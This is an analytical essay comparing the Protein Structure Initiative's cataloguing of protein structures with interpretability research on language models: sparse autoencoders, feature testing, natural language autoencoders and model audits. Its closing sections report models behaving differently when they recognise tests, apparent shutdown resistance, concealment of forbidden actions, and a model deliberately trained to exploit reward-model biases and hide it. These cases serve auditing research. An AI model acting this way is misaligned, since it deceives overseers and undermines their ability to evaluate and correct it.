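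The true gap may be wider than 31%. *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods* points out that the clustering left out about 13 million structures that AlphaFold had predicted with low confidence. It also describes a database search that linked 35 protein families of unknown function to already characterized families. These links are useful, but hundreds of thousands of clusters are still unannotated.

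In another study, 34% of the protein groups examined had no functional annotation. According to *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*, confident structural information made it possible to annotate about 17% of these unannotated groups. This is close to the share that Nadzirin and Firdaus-Raih resolved using structure in 2012, and not far from ProFunc's 23%. The three studies used different proteins and rules, so the agreement is partly luck. Still, each suggests that structure helps with roughly a fifth of proteins whose function can't be inferred from sequence.

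*Fold first, ask later* searched for structures similar to those of unannotated proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. The Protein Data Bank had a significant match for only 9% of the protein clusters, and AlphaFold's larger database had one for 47%. Adding a database made for these viruses raised the total to 69%. But a match is not enough to predict function, because the matching protein may have no known function either.

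A newer approach predicts which molecules a protein would bind without relying on a related protein. *Learning Universal Representations of Intermolecular Interactions with ATOMICA* applied this to the unannotated clusters to predict where ions and cofactors (small helper molecules) would attach. AlphaFold had predicted structures with high enough confidence for only 33,482 of the 711,705 clusters. Even a predicted ATP site would leave biologists about where the Berkeley group was with MJ0577 before the group ran laboratory tests.

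### Why a shape can mislead

One fold can have many functions. The standard example is the TIM barrel, a ring of eight strands surrounded by eight helices. Enzymes with this fold carry out a very wide range of reactions. The barrel holds the protein together, but the reaction depends on a few amino acids in the loops at one end, which evolution can change without disturbing the rest. Kumar and colleagues note that many structural genomics proteins turned out to have such common folds, which is why the structure often did not reveal the function.

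This is a particular problem for the strategy of solving one structure per family, because a relative close enough to model a protein's structure quite well can be too distant to reveal its function. A cut-off of 30% sequence identity is enough to infer the fold, but proteins above that cut-off can still differ in function. In their sequence comparisons, Nadzirin and Firdaus-Raih required more than 50% identity to transfer a molecular function from one protein to another, and even then they expected the two to share only about 70% of their Gene Ontology terms.

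A protein can also have more than one function. In ducks, the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase also serves as a structural protein in the lens of the eye, where it needs to be transparent and stable. A biologist who recognized the enzyme's active site would be right about its chemistry but miss its role in the lens.

Most important, proteins rarely work alone. The NIGMS panel argued that virtually all of them act by joining other proteins, binding small molecules, changing shape or undergoing chemical modification. A gene's sequence is informative by itself because it gives the sequence of a protein, but the panel argued that the structure of an isolated protein doesn't reliably show what happens when the protein interacts with its partners. It therefore thought that comparing the PSI with genome sequencing was misleading. The later history of MJ0577's family supports the panel on this point.

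### Reading a role from weights

For a neural network, the nearest equivalent to inferring function from structure is working out what a component does from its weights, without running the model on any text. This is easiest for an attention head, which separately selects a position to read from and determines what to write based on the content there.

Suppose the head reads a position that holds only the vector e for one token. The head's weights combine into a table W, and the head adds We to the running sum. If the model scores each possible next token by comparing the running sum with a vector p for that token, the head changes that token's score by

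p · (We)

In a toy model with two tokens, A has the vector (1, 0) and B has the vector (0, 1), for both reading and scoring. If W doubles every vector, reading A adds (2, 0), which raises A's score by 2 and leaves B's unchanged, so the head copies. If W also swaps the two numbers, reading A adds (0, 2) and raises B's score instead. These effects can be calculated for every pair of tokens without running the model. A similar calculation with the head's other weights shows which tokens the head would tend to read from. In 2021, Anthropic researchers used this kind of calculation to identify copying heads in small transformers without MLP layers.

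The calculation has the same weakness as the structure of an isolated protein. It assumes that the head reads bare token vectors and that its output goes straight to the final scores. In a large model, dozens of earlier layers have contributed to the vectors that a head in a late layer reads, and later layers process its output. As with neurons, the weights don't show which vectors the head will receive.

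Goel and colleagues addressed this problem for learned features by ranking each feature's connections using both their strength in the weights and the features' joint activity on real text.

### Telling similar features apart

Those ranked connections were the extra information in the test with Claude Opus 4.7. Only one of the two features for "green" affected the model's answer about grass. It connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model output "green". The other connected mostly to colour-code features.

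In a second example, about the colour of a sapphire, three candidate features all appeared to concern blue. On closer inspection, one seemed to be a general colour feature. Another's connections made clear that it was about red, green and blue as the group of colours computers mix to make others. Only the third was about naming the colour blue, and it was the only one that changed the model's answer (to "red") when inhibited.

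When Claude ranked the candidates in each of the ten groups, its score for a ranking was

(r − 1) / (k − 1)

where r is the place Claude gave to the right feature and k is the number of features in the group. In a group of four, first place scores 0, second place scores 1/3 and last place scores 1. To prevent the order of presentation from affecting the result, the researchers put the right feature in each position twice, so a group of four needed eight rankings.

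Claude's average score improved from 0.457 with the top passages alone to 0.381 when it also saw the connections, and to 0.355 when it saw everything. In a group of four, these scores correspond to an average place of 2.37 with the passages alone and 2.07 with everything, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Even with everything, Claude got less than a third of the way from guessing to a perfect ranking.

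The sample is too small for much confidence in these numbers. If Claude moved the right feature from last place to first in one of the ten groups, the average would fall by 0.1, about as much as the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355. Repeating the rankings in different orders doesn't help, because there are still only ten right answers. If Claude had ranked each group in a fixed but arbitrary order, the average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.12, so even the best score could be luck. The comparison between kinds of information is somewhat more reliable, since it uses the same ten groups each time.

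The experiment is mainly a reason to test whether connections predict function in a larger and more typical sample. This is plausible because a feature can affect the output only through the components that take it as input, just as a protein's role depends on what it interacts with.

### Features that match but never activate

A direction in a dictionary can look right and still fail to respond when its concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how often this happens in a small artificial network with known features. The network had 8 numbers in which to store 32 features, and it learned 22 of the features. Bal trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 128 features on the network, and counted a learned feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign.

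Bal then presented each known feature by itself, 500 times, and checked whether the matching SAE feature became active. If it did, Bal ablated it and compared the effects:

S = (drop in the known feature's output) / (average change in the other outputs)

A high value of S means that the SAE feature affects the right output and little else, while a value near 1 means that it affects all outputs about equally.

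| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered but never active | 2 | 3 |
| Median S | 134 | 68 |

In both SAEs, some features passed the usual test, but ablating them had no effect because they were already off. Bal calls these features causally inert. Both of the inert features in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999, so they were not borderline matches.

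Bal also gives a much higher figure for the degraded SAE, 77%, from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 closest matches never became active. But in SAEs trained with that setting, only about 11% of the closest matches reached the cut-off of 0.90, so most of the 17 had not been recovered. For features that pass the test, the relevant rates are the 9% and 17% in the table.

All five inert features in the table have the same cause. The network had stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions, like f₁ and f₂ in h = f₁ − f₂. The SAE learned one direction for each pair, and an SAE feature can be active only on the positive side. The negative feature therefore matched almost perfectly, apart from the sign, and never activated anything. A sign-sensitive matching rule would have rejected all five. The finding therefore partly reflects careless matching, though Bal notes that ignoring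 the sign is common practice.

Steering still worked on the same five features. When Bal forced one of the SAE features to a negative value, which it never takes on its own, the output of its opposite partner rose 310 times as much as the other outputs. A safety team could therefore use such a feature to change a model's behaviour but not to detect the concept, so the team would have to test the feature for each use separately.

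Bal repeated the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 hand-written concepts such as beekeeping and astronomy. The true directions are unknown in this case, so Bal estimated one for each concept from eight passages about it and eight about other things, and lowered the cut-off to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching features (14%) was never active. With so few cases, the true rate could be anything from under 1% to more than half. The median S of 1.63 may be more informative. It means that ablating a typical matching feature affected its own concept only slightly more than it affected the others. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

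### The cost of checking

The two fields have made a similar mistake in reporting their results. If 90% of the features in a catalogue have labels, that figure is comparable to the MCSG's 93%, because most labels are inferred from resemblance. Catalogues seldom include the share of features whose effects someone has tested by steering or ablation, which is the figure that corresponds to the MCSG's 2%.

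Interpretability researchers have much less excuse than biologists for not testing function. Nadzirin and Firdaus-Raih describe laboratory work on function as difficult, expensive and a major bottleneck. A biologist has to make the protein, purify it, guess what it might act on and obtain that substance. An interpretability researcher can ablate a feature by changing a few numbers and running the model again. Bal's whole audit of the artificial network takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor. The first check, whether a feature is ever active when its concept is present, takes almost no compute even for a large SAE.

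Structural biologists needed good guesses because they could test so few proteins. Interpretability researchers can tolerate bad guesses about a single feature, but they cannot run unlimited tests. Testing each of 34 million features on 1,000 prompts would take 34 billion runs, and the list might still lack the prompt that matters. The colour-code feature for "green" had no effect on the answer about grass, much as Mj0226 had no effect on ordinary nucleotides. Hwang and colleagues found the right molecules because they could tell from the structure roughly what to try. Goel and colleagues used the feature's connections to find the right prompt, a request for the hex value of green.

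## Whether to catalogue first or to start from a question

The case for describing parts before anyone needs the descriptions rests on four premises:

- A search for known functions misses unexpected ones.
- Each part costs less to describe when researchers describe many together.
- A catalogue helps with later questions that its makers never planned for.
- Researchers can find out afterwards what each part does.

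The alternative is to start from a problem, such as how a bacterium attacks its neighbours or why a model hides something, and describe only the parts relevant to it. The PSI produced about two-thirds of the roughly 14,000 structures from structural genomics worldwide, so its record is a good test of all four premises.

### The Protein Structure Initiative, 2000–2015

The PSI started with nine centres, which tested whether a production line could take proteins from gene to structure. In its second phase, from 2005, four large centres did most of the production, alongside six specialized ones. In the third phase, PSI:Biology, which ran from 2010 until the programme ended in 2015, the centres worked with biologists who had their own problems to solve.

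The NIGMS panel put funding for the first two phases at about $765 million, roughly a third of which was still planned spending when the panel reported in 2007. Dividing each phase's funding by the number of structures it produced gives a rough cost per structure.

| Phase | Funding | Structures | Funding per structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2000–2005 | $341 million | 1,383 | $246,000 |
| Second, 2005–2010 | $425 million | About 3,400 | $124,000 |

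The first count comes from NIGMS's *Future Structural Genomics Initiatives*, the record of an October 2008 meeting. Michalska and Joachimiak give over 1,100 structures for the first phase and over 4,800 for the two phases together. Their lower figure for the first phase would make the fall in cost steeper. The panel's own estimate was nearly $100,000 per structure, but it didn't explain how it reached that figure.

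The panel approved of the PSI's methods but not its aim. By 2007, the centres had solved 2,700 structures. For suitable proteins, the process was almost fully automatic, and the structures were as good as those from individual laboratories. Other crystallographers also benefited from automation that the PSI had helped to advance. At one synchrotron in California, it allowed about 75% of users to collect their X-ray data from their home laboratories. Many scientists told the panel that such methods were worth more than the structures.

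However, the panel concluded that the structures were mostly "divorced from biological function". It thought the best structural work happens inside research on a larger biological problem, where other experiments help to interpret the structure. A clear majority of the scientists who wrote to the institute, including some who otherwise supported the PSI, complained that it lacked biological relevance. The committee that chose the targets had no cell biologists or geneticists.

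The two sides also disagreed about the cost. The panel estimated that the PSI took 19% of the money major US funders spent on protein structures. The share rose to 26–31% when the panel allowed for the training and research on function that ordinary laboratories also pay for from their grants. Berg, the institute's director, objected that the panel's figure of $85 million a year covered more than the centres. He said the research, modelling and outreach centres cost about $65 million that year, including about $40 million for the four large production centres.

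At the 2008 meeting, about 30 scientists and administrators agreed that the centres should work on problems of biomedical significance, but they did not agree on how. The large centres were devoting about 70% of their effort to targets that the PSI network had chosen together, 15% to their own biomedical themes, and 15% to proteins that outside scientists had nominated.

The institute responded with PSI:Biology. *Quantification of the impact of PSI:Biology according to the annotations* (DePietro, Julfayev and McLaughlin, 2013) compared 117 structures from PSI:Biology partnerships with 5,613 that other US laboratories had solved outside structural genomics. The partnership proteins had about 30% more database annotations each. They had more entries for biological processes and diseases, but slightly fewer for molecular functions.

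This is good evidence that the partnerships chose different proteins, but much weaker evidence that their structures taught biologists more. DePietro and colleagues counted a protein as more relevant if biologists had studied it more, so a centre could raise its score just by picking a well-studied protein. They acknowledge a related problem, that a newly designed protein would score badly however important it was.

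### How the premises fared for proteins

**Unexpected functions.** The PSI looked at protein families that few biologists were studying, but one of the best surprises Michalska and Joachimiak describe came from a partnership with biologists who were investigating how some bacteria poison their neighbours on contact. The structure of one of the toxins, from *Yersinia kristensenii*, resembled RNase A, the type of enzyme Anfinsen had unfolded and refolded. Nobody had shown that bacteria have fully functional enzymes of this kind. Research that starts from a question can therefore lead to discoveries the researchers didn't expect.

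A catalogue also has blind spots. The production lines favoured proteins that were easy to make, purify and crystallize. According to NIGMS, membrane proteins made up nearly 30% of all proteins but less than 1% of known structures in 2008, although they are very important for medicine. Whether a protein crystallizes is no better a guide to its importance than whether it fits a biologist's favourite hypothesis.

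Funding per structure roughly halved between the first two phases. Some of that fall was a one-off, because the early money also paid for building the production lines and for equipment at synchrotrons. The rest applied mainly to easy proteins. Participants at the 2008 meeting expected proteins from animals, plants and other complex organisms to take larger, slower and more expensive projects, and warned against judging those projects by a simple count of structures. So the premise that costs fall holds for parts that can go through the same steps, but the average cost is a poor guide to the cost of parts that can't.

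A catalogue helps later users only if they can obtain and interpret what is in it. Most PSI structures went into the Protein Data Bank without a published paper, and the NIGMS panel pointed out that most biologists didn't use the archive and lacked the training to interpret its contents. One centre helped to set up a wiki where anyone could add notes on a structure, but fewer than a quarter of the centre's own structures had any notes. The PSI didn't establish a repository for its DNA clones until 2006, six years after the programme started, and the repository had still not opened when the panel met.

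Scientists found later uses for the methods more readily. Between 2003 and 2007, an international effort solved about 20 structures of proteins from the first SARS virus. By spring 2021, scientists had solved over 1,200 from the virus that causes COVID-19. Two structural genomics centres for infectious diseases contributed about 10% of these, answering an urgent question with the kind of production line that others had built for cataloguing.

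The premise that function could be worked out afterwards did worst. Annotations lagged far behind structures, and the panel saw little incentive for the centres to follow up even the few structures that were clearly important. One exception was a first-phase centre that worked on proteins related to a single disease, tuberculosis. The panel praised the lively group of researchers that had formed around it, but the PSI did not include the centre in its second phase.

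### What the archive gave AlphaFold

AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from those in the Protein Data Bank. This is the best argument for having catalogued first, but its strength depends on how many of those structures came from structural genomics.

Michalska and Joachimiak report that scientists deposited 2,814 structures in 2001 and 10,819 in 2016. If the number rose steadily in between, the total for those 16 years was about 109,000. Structural genomics programmes produced over 14,000 of these (about 13%), including about 9,400 (9%) from the PSI. AlphaFold also learned from older structures, so structural genomics probably supplied closer to a tenth of its training data. *Trends in structural coverage of the protein universe* reports a similar share of the new structures.

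This tenth is worth more than its size suggests, because a network should learn more from a new kind of protein than from another copy of a familiar one. The panel measured novelty rates of 71% for the PSI and 16% for everyone else. At those rates, the PSI would have supplied about 6,700 novel structures and other laboratories about 15,900, giving the PSI nearly 30% of the total. The true share may be lower, since the rates date from 2007 and PSI:Biology put less weight on novelty.

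The PSI also helped test prediction methods. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict structures that laboratories are about to release. The organizers need proteins whose structures will definitely be ready within about four months, and the PSI could promise that. Its structures dominated the contest's targets for several years.

Michalska and Joachimiak, who both worked in structural genomics, credit the field with enormously improving the predictions in the 2020 contest, which AlphaFold won. But about nine-tenths of the archive came from other laboratories, and the improvement also required a new kind of neural network. Retraining AlphaFold without the structural genomics structures would be one way to measure how much they contributed.

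In 2007, the panel saw "no compelling evidence" that more novel structures would decisively improve homology modelling. That was a reasonable judgement of homology modelling, which copies from the structure of one related protein at a time. The panel did not anticipate a method that would learn from the whole archive of structures.

AlphaFold was only partly an unplanned use. The PSI's stated long-range goal was to make the structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences, and AlphaFold came close to achieving that, though by a method that was not planned. The method worked because thousands of laboratories had deposited their results in one public archive, with common standards for what an entry contained. Interpretability catalogues have no such archive, and each SAE produces a different vocabulary for describing its network.

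### Two laboratories change course

Interpretability researchers have had their own version of the 2007 dispute. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now start from a safety problem and choose a proxy task, an objective test they can run on today's models to measure their progress.

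They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging their progress by how well sparse features reconstructed activations. They felt they had learned little from this in the first six months, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error implied about an SAE's usefulness. They learned more when they tested SAEs on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models.

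SAEs did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to find, for instance, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says SAEs are "actually pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses, but lose to simpler methods when the researcher already knows the concept. Earlier in 2025, Peng and others had similarly proposed using SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones.

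Some readers thought the DeepMind team was giving up too much. One commented on the post that Newton and Darwin could never have said in advance what their theories would be good for, least of all within ten years. The team conceded that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should continue it. But it argued that researchers already do more of it than they should, because they enjoy it, and that they often stay too long with ideas that aren't working. The team's own rule is to explore freely for about two weeks, then look for a task that shows whether the findings are useful.

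*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if projects must beat methods that never look inside the model, the ones that do so will survive whether or not they help anyone understand the model better. This is a real risk, though proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction a year later. Lindsey attributes this more to urgency than to any failure of catalogues. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI reported such a decline between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

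Neither team has shown that a full catalogue is impossible or useless. DeepMind's researchers say they can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with more time. SAE research continues at Anthropic, where participants in its fellowship programme described a new variant in the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*. But both teams now think that seeking a partial understanding aimed at a problem is a better use of the next year or two. They are the people best placed to build a complete catalogue, so their choice is some evidence about its value, though it doesn't settle whether one could be built.

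### Describing activations without a list of parts

An SAE describes an activation by choosing from a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without the list. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both based on the one under study. The first reads an activation and writes a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone:

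t = W(h)

ĥ = R(t)

Here h is the activation, W is the model that writes the text t, R is the model that rebuilds the activation from t, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts both models to minimize the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The text has to be under 500 tokens, so it can't repeat everything the model has read.

The procedure could succeed with text that no person could read. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages that had produced the activations. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60–80%. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned to gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving.

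NLAs can reveal faults that nobody has yet described. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found some.

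They also tested whether the texts describe something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, but it is causal evidence, which labels on SAE features usually lack.

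The texts also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the text from one NLA included the name of a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. These patterns come from claims about the passage, which anyone can check by reading it. It is harder to tell whether they also hold for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

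Here too, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes training NLAs for a small Qwen model from entirely implausible statements instead of sensible summaries. These NLAs reconstructed activations nearly as well as normal ones, although 99.3% of what they wrote was implausible. This suggests that NLA texts are sensible largely because of the starting summaries, and a misleading assumption in those summaries could survive training. An SAE feature can also be mislabelled, but the feature stays the same each time, so a researcher can correct its label once.

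### How the premises fare for networks

The premise about unexpected functions has the best support in networks, because researchers have found things they weren't looking for with both SAEs and NLAs. But an NLA describes each activation afresh and doesn't build a catalogue. Its findings therefore support describing a network broadly without starting from a question, though they don't show that the description should be a list of parts.

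Neurons have some advantages over learned features for later uses. Shone and Dunlap took automated descriptions of neurons and had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick out the ones relevant to a new task. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. The descriptions had not been written for these tasks, so this is the kind of reuse that cataloguers hope for.

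The premise that function can be studied later is more plausible for networks than it was for proteins, because testing a component takes much less time and effort. An AI agent can describe a feature and test it in the same session. That removes the main reason the premise failed in biology, but also much of the reason for separating description from testing.

### Short-lived models and cheap descriptions

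A proteome changes so slowly that a structure solved in 2001 was still useful for training AlphaFold nearly two decades later. Language models are replaced much faster. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, and by December Lindsey was describing Claude Mythos 5.2. Because descriptions of neurons mostly don't carry over to independently trained models, a catalogue has to be useful enough within months to justify the work of making it.

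Suppose a catalogue costs C to make. Answering a question about the model costs q without the catalogue and r with it. Making the catalogue first saves money if

n × (q − r) > C

where n is the number of questions researchers ask before they stop using the model. If the catalogue takes 1,000 hours of work and cuts the cost of each question from 10 hours to 4, it pays off after 167 questions. Biologists could reach such a number over decades. A safety team with a few weeks before a release probably could not, though an open model with thousands of fine-tuned versions might attract enough questions.

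AI agents greatly reduce the time needed for mass description, but they also reduce the time needed to investigate a single question. They therefore favour cataloguing only if they reduce C by a larger factor than q − r. If they cut all three times to a tenth, the catalogue takes 100 hours and each question takes 1 hour without it or 0.4 with it, so the break-even point is still 167 questions. Agents may well speed up cataloguing more, since describing neurons is repetitive work that thousands of them can do at once, while an investigation has to proceed step by step. If they cut C to a tenth but q and r only to half, the break-even point falls to about 34 questions.

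This calculation leaves out the value of a discovery that nobody would have made by starting from a question. One unexpected finding about a dangerous fault could justify the whole cost, so the case for cataloguing AI models depends mainly on whether catalogues reveal such faults.

### A named behaviour and an unknown fault

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. The auditors now had a named behaviour, evaluation awareness, and wanted to reduce it. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt telling it that it was in a test and on one telling it that it was talking to a real user, and took the difference:

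v = h_test − h_real

They then reran the tests while subtracting a multiple of v from the model's activations. The model now misbehaved about 8% of the time.

This took a pair of prompts and no catalogue. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that SAEs did not do better, despite years of work partly aimed at finding cleaner directions for concepts. When researchers can name a behaviour, it makes sense to write examples with and without it and work from those. Sometimes they don't need to look inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Reading a model's reasoning depends on models continuing to write it down, and Lindsey no longer assumes they will.

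The unknown fault was in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an AI agent tools and asked it to find out what was wrong with the model and why.

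With an NLA, the agent could find the underlying cause without access to the model's training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of that answer, which referred to known biases of reward models. An SAE trained on ordinary text did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases. In earlier audits of the same model, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the data that contained the invented documents. The catalogue of features worked when it included the relevant one, but someone auditing a real model could not know beforehand whether it did.

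The comparison isn't entirely even, because the NLA started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fictional study. The auditors also needed to choose the right layer, since an NLA trained on a later one never mentioned reward models. The NLA helped the agent explain the odd behaviours it found, but didn't help it find significantly more of them.

Starting from a question also misled some of the agents. Those that could search all of the training data did worse than those that could search only the early part, which contained the invented documents. The agents with all of the data usually attributed the fault to later training and spent most of their time searching the data from that stage. Those with only the early data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

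When a fault is unknown, it is better to describe the model broadly before settling on a hypothesis. Auditors should describe the suspect model while it is behaving oddly, because a general catalogue made beforehand from ordinary text is likely to lack the entry they need. Each suggestion still needs a targeted test, such as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' search for the mismatched Russian examples. Auditors may also have to switch approaches partway through. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 were designed to measure misalignment, and evaluation awareness became a named behaviour only after a perfect score made the auditors suspicious.
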